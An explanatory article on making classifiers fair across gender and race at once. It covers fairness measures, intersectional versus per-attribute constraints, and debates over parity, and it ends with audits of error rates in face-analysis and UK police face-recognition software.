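# Making one classifier fair by gender and race at once, and what it costs in accuracy

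## Background: classifiers, protected attributes and fairness measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably will not. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use classifiers to make, or help make, decisions about people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how these decisions, and the mistakes among them, differ between groups. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as gender or race. A classifier should not treat people unfairly because of them.

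Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) observe in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* that most early research dealt with one protected attribute at a time. People in a single-attribute group, such as women, share a value of one attribute, while people in an intersectional group, such as Black women, share values of two. A developer who cares about both gender and race can impose a per-attribute constraint on each, which limits the disparity between men and women and, separately, the disparity between racial groups. An intersectional constraint is stricter, because it limits the disparity between all the groups that the combined attributes produce. A classifier can satisfy both per-attribute constraints and still violate the intersectional one. Either kind of constraint shrinks the set of classifiers the developer may choose from, which usually lowers accuracy.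 The accuracy cost is the accuracy of the unconstrained classifier minus that of the constrained one, in percentage points.

### From a score to a decision

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses the example of a bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can examine. The bank trains a classifier on its records of past borrowers, with age group, education level, income category and marital status as features. The staff then examine only the applications that the classifier marks as promising.

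Such a classifier often computes a score R from an applicant's features, where a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The bank picks a threshold t, approves applicants with R > t and rejects the rest. Lowering the threshold approves more people who would repay but also more who would default, so the bank's choice of t affects which mistakes it makes.

Once the true outcomes are known, every case falls into one of four boxes. True positives (TP) repaid and got a positive decision; false negatives (FN) repaid but got a negative one. False positives (FP) defaulted after a positive decision, and true negatives (TN) are the defaulters whom the classifier turned down. Two rates follow:

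- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true or recorded label is positive. For a group of N people, this is (TP + FN) / N.

In this literature, "positive" usually means the favourable outcome. Work on criminal justice sometimes counts re-offending as the positive class instead, so a false positive is a person who the classifier wrongly predicts will re-offend. Comparing error rates from two papers therefore requires checking which outcome each one counts as positive.

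### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). It counts every correct decision equally, and when positives are rare, most correct decisions are easy rejections. Two other measures are more sensitive to how the positives are classified.

The F1-score combines precision, TP / (TP + FP), with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

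F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four boxes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the decisions carry no information about the labels. Take 1,000 invented cases of which 100 are positive:

| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
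| A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 92% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 10 | 890 | 92% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

B rejects thirty more people who deserved a positive decision than A does, and thirty more who did not, so its accuracy is the same but its F1 is more than a quarter lower. A classifier that rejects everyone is only two percentage points less accurate, but its F1 and MCC are zero by convention.

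How much a second protected attribute seems to reduce performance depends on the measure. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied eleven fairness methods to five datasets. The average loss of accuracy was 1.8 points with one protected attribute and 2.0 with two, but the average loss of F1 nearly doubled, from 0.007 to 0.013, as did the loss of MCC, from 0.011 to 0.020. Their F1 is a macro-average, the mean of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes. Averaging the two makes the change smaller. In the invented example, the macro-averaged F1 falls only from 0.78 to 0.69.

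### Measures of fairness

The simplest fairness measure ignores the true labels. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision:

SR = (TP + FP) / N

Statistical parity holds when every group has the same selection rate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the condition that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographics as the population they come from. The statistical parity gap is the difference in selection rate between two groups or, when there are more than two, the highest selection rate minus the lowest.

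*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two measures that use the labels. Equal opportunity holds when all groups have the same true positive rate (TPR). In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The equal opportunity gap is the largest group TPR minus the smallest. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires all groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR).

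These requirements can conflict. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, a bank has 6,000 applicants with long work experience, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, a tenth of whom do. Suppose the classifier has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the bank selects 43% of the experienced applicants and 34% of the young ones. Now suppose the bank selects 30% of each group and keeps both TPRs at 70%. Statistical parity holds, but the FPR is 10% for experienced applicants and 26% for young ones, so young applicants who will default are much more likely to be selected than experienced applicants who will default.

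The reason is a short piece of algebra. If p is a group's base rate, then

SR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and when two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case the classifier selects good and bad applicants at the same rate, and the bank might as well draw lots.

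People disagree about which requirement should take priority. Statistical parity is practical because an auditor can compute it immediately, without waiting ten years to see who repays a loan. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for an equivalent check when organisations use profiling to pick people for investigation. But Hardt and colleagues note that a lender could satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They add that even a perfect classifier violates statistical parity when base rates differ between groups.

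Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) respond in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that differences in base rate often result from racism, poverty and other structural disadvantage, so a classifier that reproduces the labels perpetuates the injustice. Much depends on what the label records. Repayment is an event, whereas "suitable for the job" in an old personnel file may be only a manager's opinion, and equalized odds inherits any bias in that opinion.

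The last measure turns the comparison of selection rates into a fraction. A group's impact ratio is its own selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

Impact ratio = SR of the group / highest SR

US practice flags values under 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, 1970s federal guidance whose legal standing is now in doubt. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind their interpretive parts. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected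 for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The threshold is still used as a statistical convention, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses it as the standard example of a fixed cut-off in fairness audits.

### Four groups of equal size

A small example is enough to show how these measures behave with two attributes. Four groups have the same number of members, and their base rates are as follows. (Chen and colleagues use the same four percentages as rates of favourable decisions.)

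| | White | Non-white | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Women | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Both genders | 40% | 30% | 35% |

Because the groups are equally large, the rate for all men is the average of 50% and 40%, or 45%, and the overall rates for women and for each racial group are calculated the same way. The gender gap is 45 − 25 = 20 points, and the race gap is 40 − 30 = 10 points. The largest gap between any two of the four intersectional groups is between white men and non-white women, at 50 − 20 = 30 points.

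A classifier that makes no mistakes has selection rates equal to the base rates, so its statistical parity gaps are 20 points by gender, 10 by race and 30 across the four groups. Its lowest impact ratio is 0.56 by gender and 0.75 by race. For intersectional groups, Ghosh and colleagues recommend dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest, which gives 0.40 across the four groups. All three ratios fall below the four-fifths threshold. The equal opportunity gap is zero for any grouping, and equalized odds also holds. Achieving statistical parity here therefore requires some wrong decisions, and the number depends on how the decisions change.

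An imperfect classifier, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in every group, would select 45%, 38%, 31% and 24% of the four groups. It also satisfies equalized odds, and its largest statistical parity gap is 21 points. This gap is smaller than the perfect classifier's only because errors bring the groups' selection rates closer together.

### Where the idea of intersectionality comes from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality". Her paper *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) criticised the "single-axis framework", in which courts looked for race discrimination or for sex discrimination and so missed what happened to people exposed to both. Her leading example was a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, at its St. Louis plant before 1970, and when it laid off its most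 recent hires in January 1974, every Black woman in production lost her job. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women for years, but Crenshaw pointed out that those women were white. The court sent the race claim to another lawsuit and ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over either kind of discrimination "but not a combination of both". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), did not fully accept that reasoning but upheld part of the result on other grounds. Crenshaw acknowledged that some other courts had protected Black women as such. She also argued that the combined disadvantage is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. The four-group example is mild by that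 standard, because its 30-point gap equals the gender gap plus the race gap.

### Two datasets and three places to intervene

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the same two public datasets. One of them, Adult, holds about 49,000 records from the US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only 24% of the people in it do, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 76% accurate.

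The COMPAS dataset covers 7,214 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will re-offend. It is named after a risk-scoring tool, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Bargh and colleagues recount that the tool's designers had built it to be fair by one measure, the reliability of its positive predictions, but it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants. The tool became notorious for these errors.

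A developer who finds a disparity can intervene at three points, and Ferrara describes the advantages of each. The first is before training, when the developer can change the data, for example by giving some records more weight than others. Any standard learning algorithm can then use the changed data, but the changes may remove legitimate patterns, and there is seldom a guarantee about how much accuracy will fall.

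One can change the training by adding a fairness constraint or penalty to the objective that the algorithm optimises. This typically gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but such a method works only for particular kinds of model.

Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its decisions, for example by using a different score threshold for each group. This avoids retraining and suits systems already in use, but the adjustments often make the predictions worse.

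## Choosing the groups and the measure

A developer who wants a classifier to be fair by gender and race must choose which groups to compare and how to turn the groups' rates into a score. The same classifier can pass under one choice and fail badly under another.

### Three families of groups

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) describes three ways to define the groups. The first uses one attribute at a time, so the groups overlap, because everyone has both a gender and a race. The second uses intersectional groups, which combine all the attributes, so each person belongs to exactly one. The third includes all of these groups and every partial combination. With gender, race and disability, for example, it includes women, Black women and disabled Black women.

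For M attributes with two values each, the three families contain 2M, 2^M and 3^M groups. (The last figure counts the whole population as a group.)

| Attributes | Single-attribute groups | Intersectional groups | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

With two genders and two races, an intersectional constraint covers four groups, the same number as separate constraints for gender and race. The number of groups becomes a problem only with more attributes.

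*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) goes beyond combinations of attributes and allows any family of subgroups that simple enough rules can define. One of its experiments used 18 protected attributes and protected every group defined by a linear threshold, meaning everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off. There are infinitely many such rules, but the family cannot include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit how complex the rules may be, so that a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for all the groups at once.

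### A classifier that passes by race and by gender

Kearns and colleagues give a short example of what per-attribute constraints can miss. Half of a population is Black and half is white, half are men and half are women, and gender is independent of race. A classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Its selection rates are:

| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
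| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The statistical parity gap is zero by gender and zero by race. Across the four intersectional groups it is 100 points, the largest possible, because the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. Checking equal opportunity separately by gender and by race does not reveal the problem either. If half of the people in each group deserve a positive decision, each group's true positive rate equals its selection rate, so the table also shows the true positive rates, which are also equal by gender and by race.

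Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering". It can happen without anyone intending it, because a learning algorithm that must satisfy only the two per-attribute constraints can offset a low rate for Black women with high rates for white women and Black men. They found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

### Why an intersectional cap also covers gender and race

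An intersectional constraint rules out this kind of offsetting, and it also limits the gender gap and the race gap. The proof takes only a few lines. Let a be the lowest selection rate of any intersectional group and b the highest, and let w be the share of women who are Black. Then

SR(women) = w × SR(Black women) + (1 − w) × SR(white women)

A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so the rate for women lies between a and b. So do the rates for men, for Black people and for white people. Two numbers between a and b cannot be further apart than a and b themselves, and therefore

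gender gap ≤ b − a, and race gap ≤ b − a

If the developer caps the intersectional gap at 5 points, neither the gender gap nor the race gap can exceed 5 points. The same reasoning applies to ratios, so the lowest single-attribute rate divided by the highest is at least a / b. It also applies to true positive rates, where w is the share of Black women among women whose true label is positive, and to false positive rates, where w is their share among women whose true label is negative. Including more races or attributes only adds terms to the average. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) represents the attributes as the dimensions of a hypercube and finds that fairness at the finest level carries over to every coarser level.

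The converse is false. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women has gender and race gaps of zero, but its b − a is 100 points. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, identified conditions under which per-attribute fairness determines intersectional fairness exactly. For other cases, they proved high-probability bounds that a developer can compute from per-attribute fairness and a few other statistics. These bounds are useful when the data contain too few Black women to measure their selection rate directly.

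The weights in the average can produce surprising results. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapted from a medical dataset:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

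Within each race the university admits gender A more often, but overall it admits gender B more often, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, whose admission rate is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone who looked only at single-attribute groups would conclude that gender A is worse off by 5 points. The proof still holds, because the intersectional gap of 24 points is larger than both the gender gap of 5 and the race gap of 16.

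### Differences and ratios

The simplest score is the largest difference between any two groups. Its value depends on which groups the developer compares. *APFEx* (2025) defines one version that compares groups within each attribute separately and another that compares intersectional groups. In the Kearns example, the per-attribute version is 0 and the intersectional version is 100 points.

The measured gap also depends on whether each group is compared with another group or with the whole population. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) uses the population as the reference, which gives a gap of 50 points in the Kearns example instead of 100. If each group may differ from the population average by up to 5 points, two groups can be 10 points apart.

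A ratio is more informative than a difference when selection is rare. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a loan. When selection is common, the ratio of selection rates can understate the disparity in rejections. In the admissions example, the lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.74, not far below the four-fifths threshold. But the university rejects 7% of one group and 31% of another, so an applicant from the less favoured group is 4.5 times as likely to be rejected.

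Foulds and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the ratio for every outcome, rejections included. By their definition, a classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome y and every pair of intersectional groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the largest absolute value of the log ratio. Zero means parity, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22. In the admissions example, ε is 1.51 across the four groups, 0.23 by gender and 0.87 by race, so the intersectional value is again the highest. One group can be at most e^ε times as likely as another to receive a given outcome. At ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, a lender could approve white men up to three times as often as white women.

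If a classifier rejects everyone in some group, ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues therefore offer a smoothed version, which adds a small constant α to the count of each outcome before computing the rates. With 250 people in each group of the Kearns example, ε rises from 5.5 to 7.8 when α is lowered from 1 to 0.1. When there are many attributes, most groups have few members, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that α then determines the score.

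Foulds and colleagues suggest that people who regard differences in base rate as legitimate subtract the ε of the labels from the ε of the classifier. The difference measures how much disparity the classifier has added, and it is always zero for a perfect classifier.

### Weighting groups by size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Their condition for statistical parity is that, for every group g in the chosen family,

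P(g) × |SR(g) − SR(everyone)| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. In their example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 points below the average, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has the same gap of 50 points scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The weighted gap is easiest to understand as a headcount. Among 1,000 applicants, the classifier accepts 125 fewer Black women than it would at the average rate, but only five fewer members of the small group, which means it accepts none of them.

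The table below applies the measures to intersectional groups in four examples. The first is the perfect classifier from the background section, where four groups of equal size have base rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. In the last, the classifier accepts half of applicants overall but rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

| Example | Largest difference | Smallest ratio | ε | Largest weighted gap |
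|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.038 |
| University admissions | 24 points | 0.74 | 1.51 | 0.027 |
| Only Black men and white women accepted | 100 points | 0 | infinite | 0.125 |
| Group of 1%, all rejected | 50.5 points | 0 | infinite | 0.005 |

The ranking of the cases depends on the measure. The admissions process looks fairer than the perfect classifier by difference and by ratio, but less fair by ε because its rejection rates are unequal. The weighted gap makes the total exclusion of a small group look like the mildest of the four cases.

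Weighting can also change which group appears worst off. In the admissions example, gender B of race 2 has the lowest admission rate, but gender A of race 2, with more than three times as many applicants, has the largest weighted gap.

When gaps are weighted by group size, a classifier can also pass for every intersectional group but fail for a single-attribute group. Suppose it selects 40% of women and 60% of men, whatever their race, and the four intersectional groups are equally large. The overall selection rate is 50%, so each intersectional group has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, while women as a whole have a gap of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.03, every intersectional group would pass but women as a whole would fail. A developer who uses this measure therefore needs to check the single-attribute groups separately.

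Kearns and colleagues adopted the weights because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Foulds and colleagues accept that a utilitarian might defend the weighting, since it gives priority to disparities that affect more people, but they object that minorities are often the people most exposed to discrimination.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that a group whose share of the population is smaller than the tolerance has essentially no protection. The weighting may also discourage an organisation from collecting data. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the organisation collects more data and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, even though the classifier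 is no less accurate for the minority than before.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose instead that the classifier reach some minimum level of performance, such as 70% accuracy, for every group. This removes the incentive to level down, which means narrowing a disparity by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the worse-off group. Levelling down improves every parity score in the table, but it doesn't help the worst-served group reach the minimum. However, a minimum allows any amount of inequality above it.

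A newer measure, mutual information, combines several attributes in one number and also works for decisions with more than two outcomes. *MIFair* (2026) uses it as a general fairness criterion. Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict the decision, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In the Kearns example, neither gender nor race alone helps predict the decision, but together they determine it completely, so the mutual information is one bit. For the excluded group of 1%, it is only about 0.01 bits, so this measure also discounts small groups.

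For gender and race alone, there is little reason to give smaller groups less weight. The intersectional groups are few and usually large enough to measure, so an unweighted difference or ratio across them is a better default. Rejection rates should be reported alongside selection rates.

### Additive and intersectional discrimination

One might expect a measure of intersectional fairness to detect the extra disadvantage that Crenshaw described, beyond racism and sexism added together. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures do. They define the interaction between gender and race as

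Δ = SR(Black women) − SR(white women) − SR(Black men) + SR(white men)

Discrimination is additive if gender and race each affect the outcome and Δ is zero. The four-group example from the background section is additive, since Δ is 20 − 30 − 40 + 50 = 0. Discrimination is purely intersectional if neither attribute has an effect on its own but Δ is not zero. The Kearns example is purely intersectional, since the gender and race gaps are both zero and Δ is 0 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −200 points.

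Kanubala and Valera generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each. The applicants had a random gender and race, an education level, an income and savings, and they asked for loans of various sizes and durations. Three coefficients controlled how strongly gender, race and the combination of the two influenced approval:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
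| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Additive and intersectional | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the approvals: the smallest ratio between groups, a log-ratio measure like differential fairness, a version of it that compares each group with the population, and the size-weighted gap. On all four, the additive dataset scored worse than the intersectional one, and the dataset with both kinds of discrimination scored worst. They then varied the strength of each kind separately. All four scores rose steadily in both cases, so a given score could come from either kind. They also trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset and applied eight measures to its predictions. Smoothed differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues designed for intersectional groups,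 did not distinguish the two kinds either.

The ranking of the datasets is weak evidence that the measures are less sensitive to intersectional discrimination, because it depends on the coefficients Kanubala and Valera chose and they generated each dataset only once. The intersectional dataset also does not fit their own definition. Its extra coefficient affects only Black women, but a change in their approval rate also changes the overall rates for women and for Black people. If the groups were equally large and a lender approved 20% of Black women and 50% of every other group, it would approve 35% of women and 50% of men.

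The finding that these measures fail to separate the two kinds of discrimination is firmer, because arithmetic confirms it. For white men, Black men, white women and Black women, in that order, selection rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% are additive, while rates of 50%, 50%, 50% and 20% have an interaction of −30 points. Both sets have a largest difference of 30 points, a smallest ratio of 0.40 and an ε of 0.92, because these three measures depend only on the highest and lowest rates, whereas Δ depends on all four.

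A developer who wants to know which kind of discrimination is present should therefore compute Δ as well. But whether there is an interaction depends on whether the rates are compared as differences or ratios. If the selection rate is 50% for white people and 40% for Black people of one gender, and 30% and 24% for the other, being Black multiplies the rate by 0.8 for both genders. There is then no interaction in ratios, but Δ is 4 percentage points.

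The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to limit disparity, since a cap on the largest difference works whatever the cause. It matters more in court because, as Kanubala and Valera point out, European and US law often does not accommodate intersectional claims unless the claimant can break them down into separate effects of each attribute.

### Does parity between subgroups amount to fairness?

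Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, rejects the idea that intersectional fairness means parity between subgroups. One of her arguments concerns where to stop dividing people. She imagines a company whose hiring algorithm has learned from 25 years of records to prefer white men to Asian women. The company could require parity between all combinations of race and gender. But the algorithm might also have learned to prefer Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The company would then have to decide whether to protect the second group of Asian men too.

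If the company should keep dividing people by more attributes, it has no obvious place to stop. Thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion groups, most of them empty or nearly empty. Dividing as far as possible leads to parity between individuals, which no longer has anything to do with racism or sexism. If the company stops earlier, Kong argues, its choice of groups is as arbitrary as the choice to look at race alone. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the same problem with ordinary survey categories. Six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations already make 2,520 groups, and constraints on all of them could leave the developer without any acceptable classifier.

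One way to limit the groups is to use only the attributes that the law protects. Kong replies that the law changes, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is recent. Kearns and colleagues stop dividing people into smaller groups when the data no longer support reliable estimates. That limit is principled, but it does not settle which attributes to begin with. Kong also objects that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression it suffers.

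A better answer is that an incomplete list can still be an improvement. The regress argument shows that no list of groups is final, but that is no reason to prefer a shorter one. By the proof above, dividing groups further never loosens an unweighted cap on the coarser groups, so a developer who protects the combinations of gender and race and later adds disability keeps the protection already in place.

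Kong also argues that these measures treat race and gender as attributes and ignore racism and sexism as systems. She discusses face recognition programs that made the most errors on Black women. Their training data contained few pictures of Black women, which she traces to the assumptions of the image collectors, the lack of diversity among engineers and the conditions of low-paid data workers. Equalising the error rates would not change any of these causes. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a review of the AI fairness literature, finds that many papers reduce intersectionality to parity between subgroups and leave out power and inequality.

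Some forms of exclusion do not show up in the measures. Kong cites a nonbinary traveller's account of airport body scanners, whose operators must select "male" or "female" before a scan. The scanner flags the traveller's body as anomalous under either setting. Nobody can compare false alarm rates for nonbinary people if the system does not record them as a group.

Kong also doubts that equal rates are always fair. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy programme, an equal admission rate of one third admits ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that it may be fairer to admit two or all three of the Black women, because Black women are so rare in the field and face obstacles that white men do not.

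People who use these measures can accept much of this. Foulds and colleagues base their own case for parity on structural oppression and assume that groups have similar potential. Someone has to measure a disparity before anyone can trace its cause, and researchers found the errors that Kong analyses by breaking down error rates by gender and skin type. Kong herself calls parity between subgroups a step forward, though an insufficient one. The admissions example is harder to answer. A developer who agrees with her could still use group selection rates and set a higher target for Black women, but would need an argument about justice to defend that target, since none of the measures justifies it.

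## Auditing error rates by gender and race together

The measures in the previous section require each group's error rates, which an auditor estimates by running the classifier on people whose true labels are on record and counting the mistakes in each group. The counts show which group fares worst and help a developer choose a constraint. If the disadvantage of Black women is only the sum of a gender effect and a race effect, closing the gender and race gaps also closes theirs, provided the errors stay additive. If their disadvantage is larger than that sum, separate constraints on gender and race may leave part of it in place.

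When the two effects simply add up, the error rate for Black women is

white women's rate + Black men's rate − white men's rate

Any excess over this figure is the interaction Δ from the previous section, computed from error rates instead of selection rates.

### Gender Shades

The best-known early audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They therefore assembled their own collection of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the portraits by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology.

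The table gives the share of each group that two of the programs misclassified, as reported by Buolamwini and Gebru. The last column gives the error rate that darker-skinned women would have if the effects of gender and skin type simply added together.

| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
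| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women was higher than the sum predicts by 13 percentage points for Microsoft's program and 16 for IBM's. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance does not plausibly explain either excess. A third program, Face++, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Its error rate for lighter-skinned men was about the same as for darker-skinned men, so an auditor who tested it only on men would have found no effect of skin type.

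As a ratio, however, the gender gap is smaller among darker-skinned people. IBM's error rate for women was about 3 times the rate for men among darker-skinned people and about 24 times among lighter-skinned people. But the larger ratio depends on the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men, which amounts to a single misclassified man.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Within about a year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply at the companies named in the first audit, to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Amazon's rate was roughly as high as those of the first three companies before they improved.

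### Face recognition in British policing

UK police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million of these photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software used for these searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The Home Office commissioned the test from the laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute.

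The test subjects were 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 white women, 86 white men, 53 Asian women and 45 Asian men. The laboratory searched for their pictures among about 180,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 from each group. In 3,513 searches the database held another photograph of the same person, and failure to return it was a miss. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any candidate whose similarity score exceeded the chosen threshold was a false positive.

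The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the test on the same people with software that the Home Office plans to use in its new face-matching service. The two products' thresholds are on different scales. The table shows each product at one threshold low enough to produce false positives and one high enough to produce misses.

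| Software and error | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women | Black women, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, false positives (threshold 0.8) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Cognitec, misses (0.9) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% |
| Idemia, false positives (2010) | 3.8% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
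| Idemia, misses (7727) | 4.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.4% |

Cognitec's false positives are the clearest case of a disadvantage larger than the race and gender gaps added together. The rate for Black women is 9.4 points above the additive figure, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points based on the laboratory's standard errors. Results by gender alone would have misleadingly suggested a problem for women in general, because the rate was 3.8% for all women and 1.5% for all men, yet the software produced almost no false positives for white women. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate for Black women was 72%, compared with an additive figure of 33%. The rates for the other groups were 27% for Black men, 15% for white women and 8% for white men.

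The pattern reverses in two places. Asian men had more false positives than Asian women, but the difference is well within sampling error. At the stricter Cognitec threshold, the software missed Black men most often, and Black women did better than the sum predicts. That result is also uncertain, because the 5.5-point shortfall has a margin of error of 8 points. Still, it shows that the worst-off group can depend on which error the auditor counts.

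A false positive can do more harm than a miss. It can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph resembles the picture, while a miss usually has little effect on the person in the picture, whom the police treat as absent from the database. Because the software tends to return people of the same gender and ethnicity as the person in the picture, the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results to match recent arrests. Black women accounted for 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they made up 9% of the top candidates in searches for people not in the database. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the candidates.

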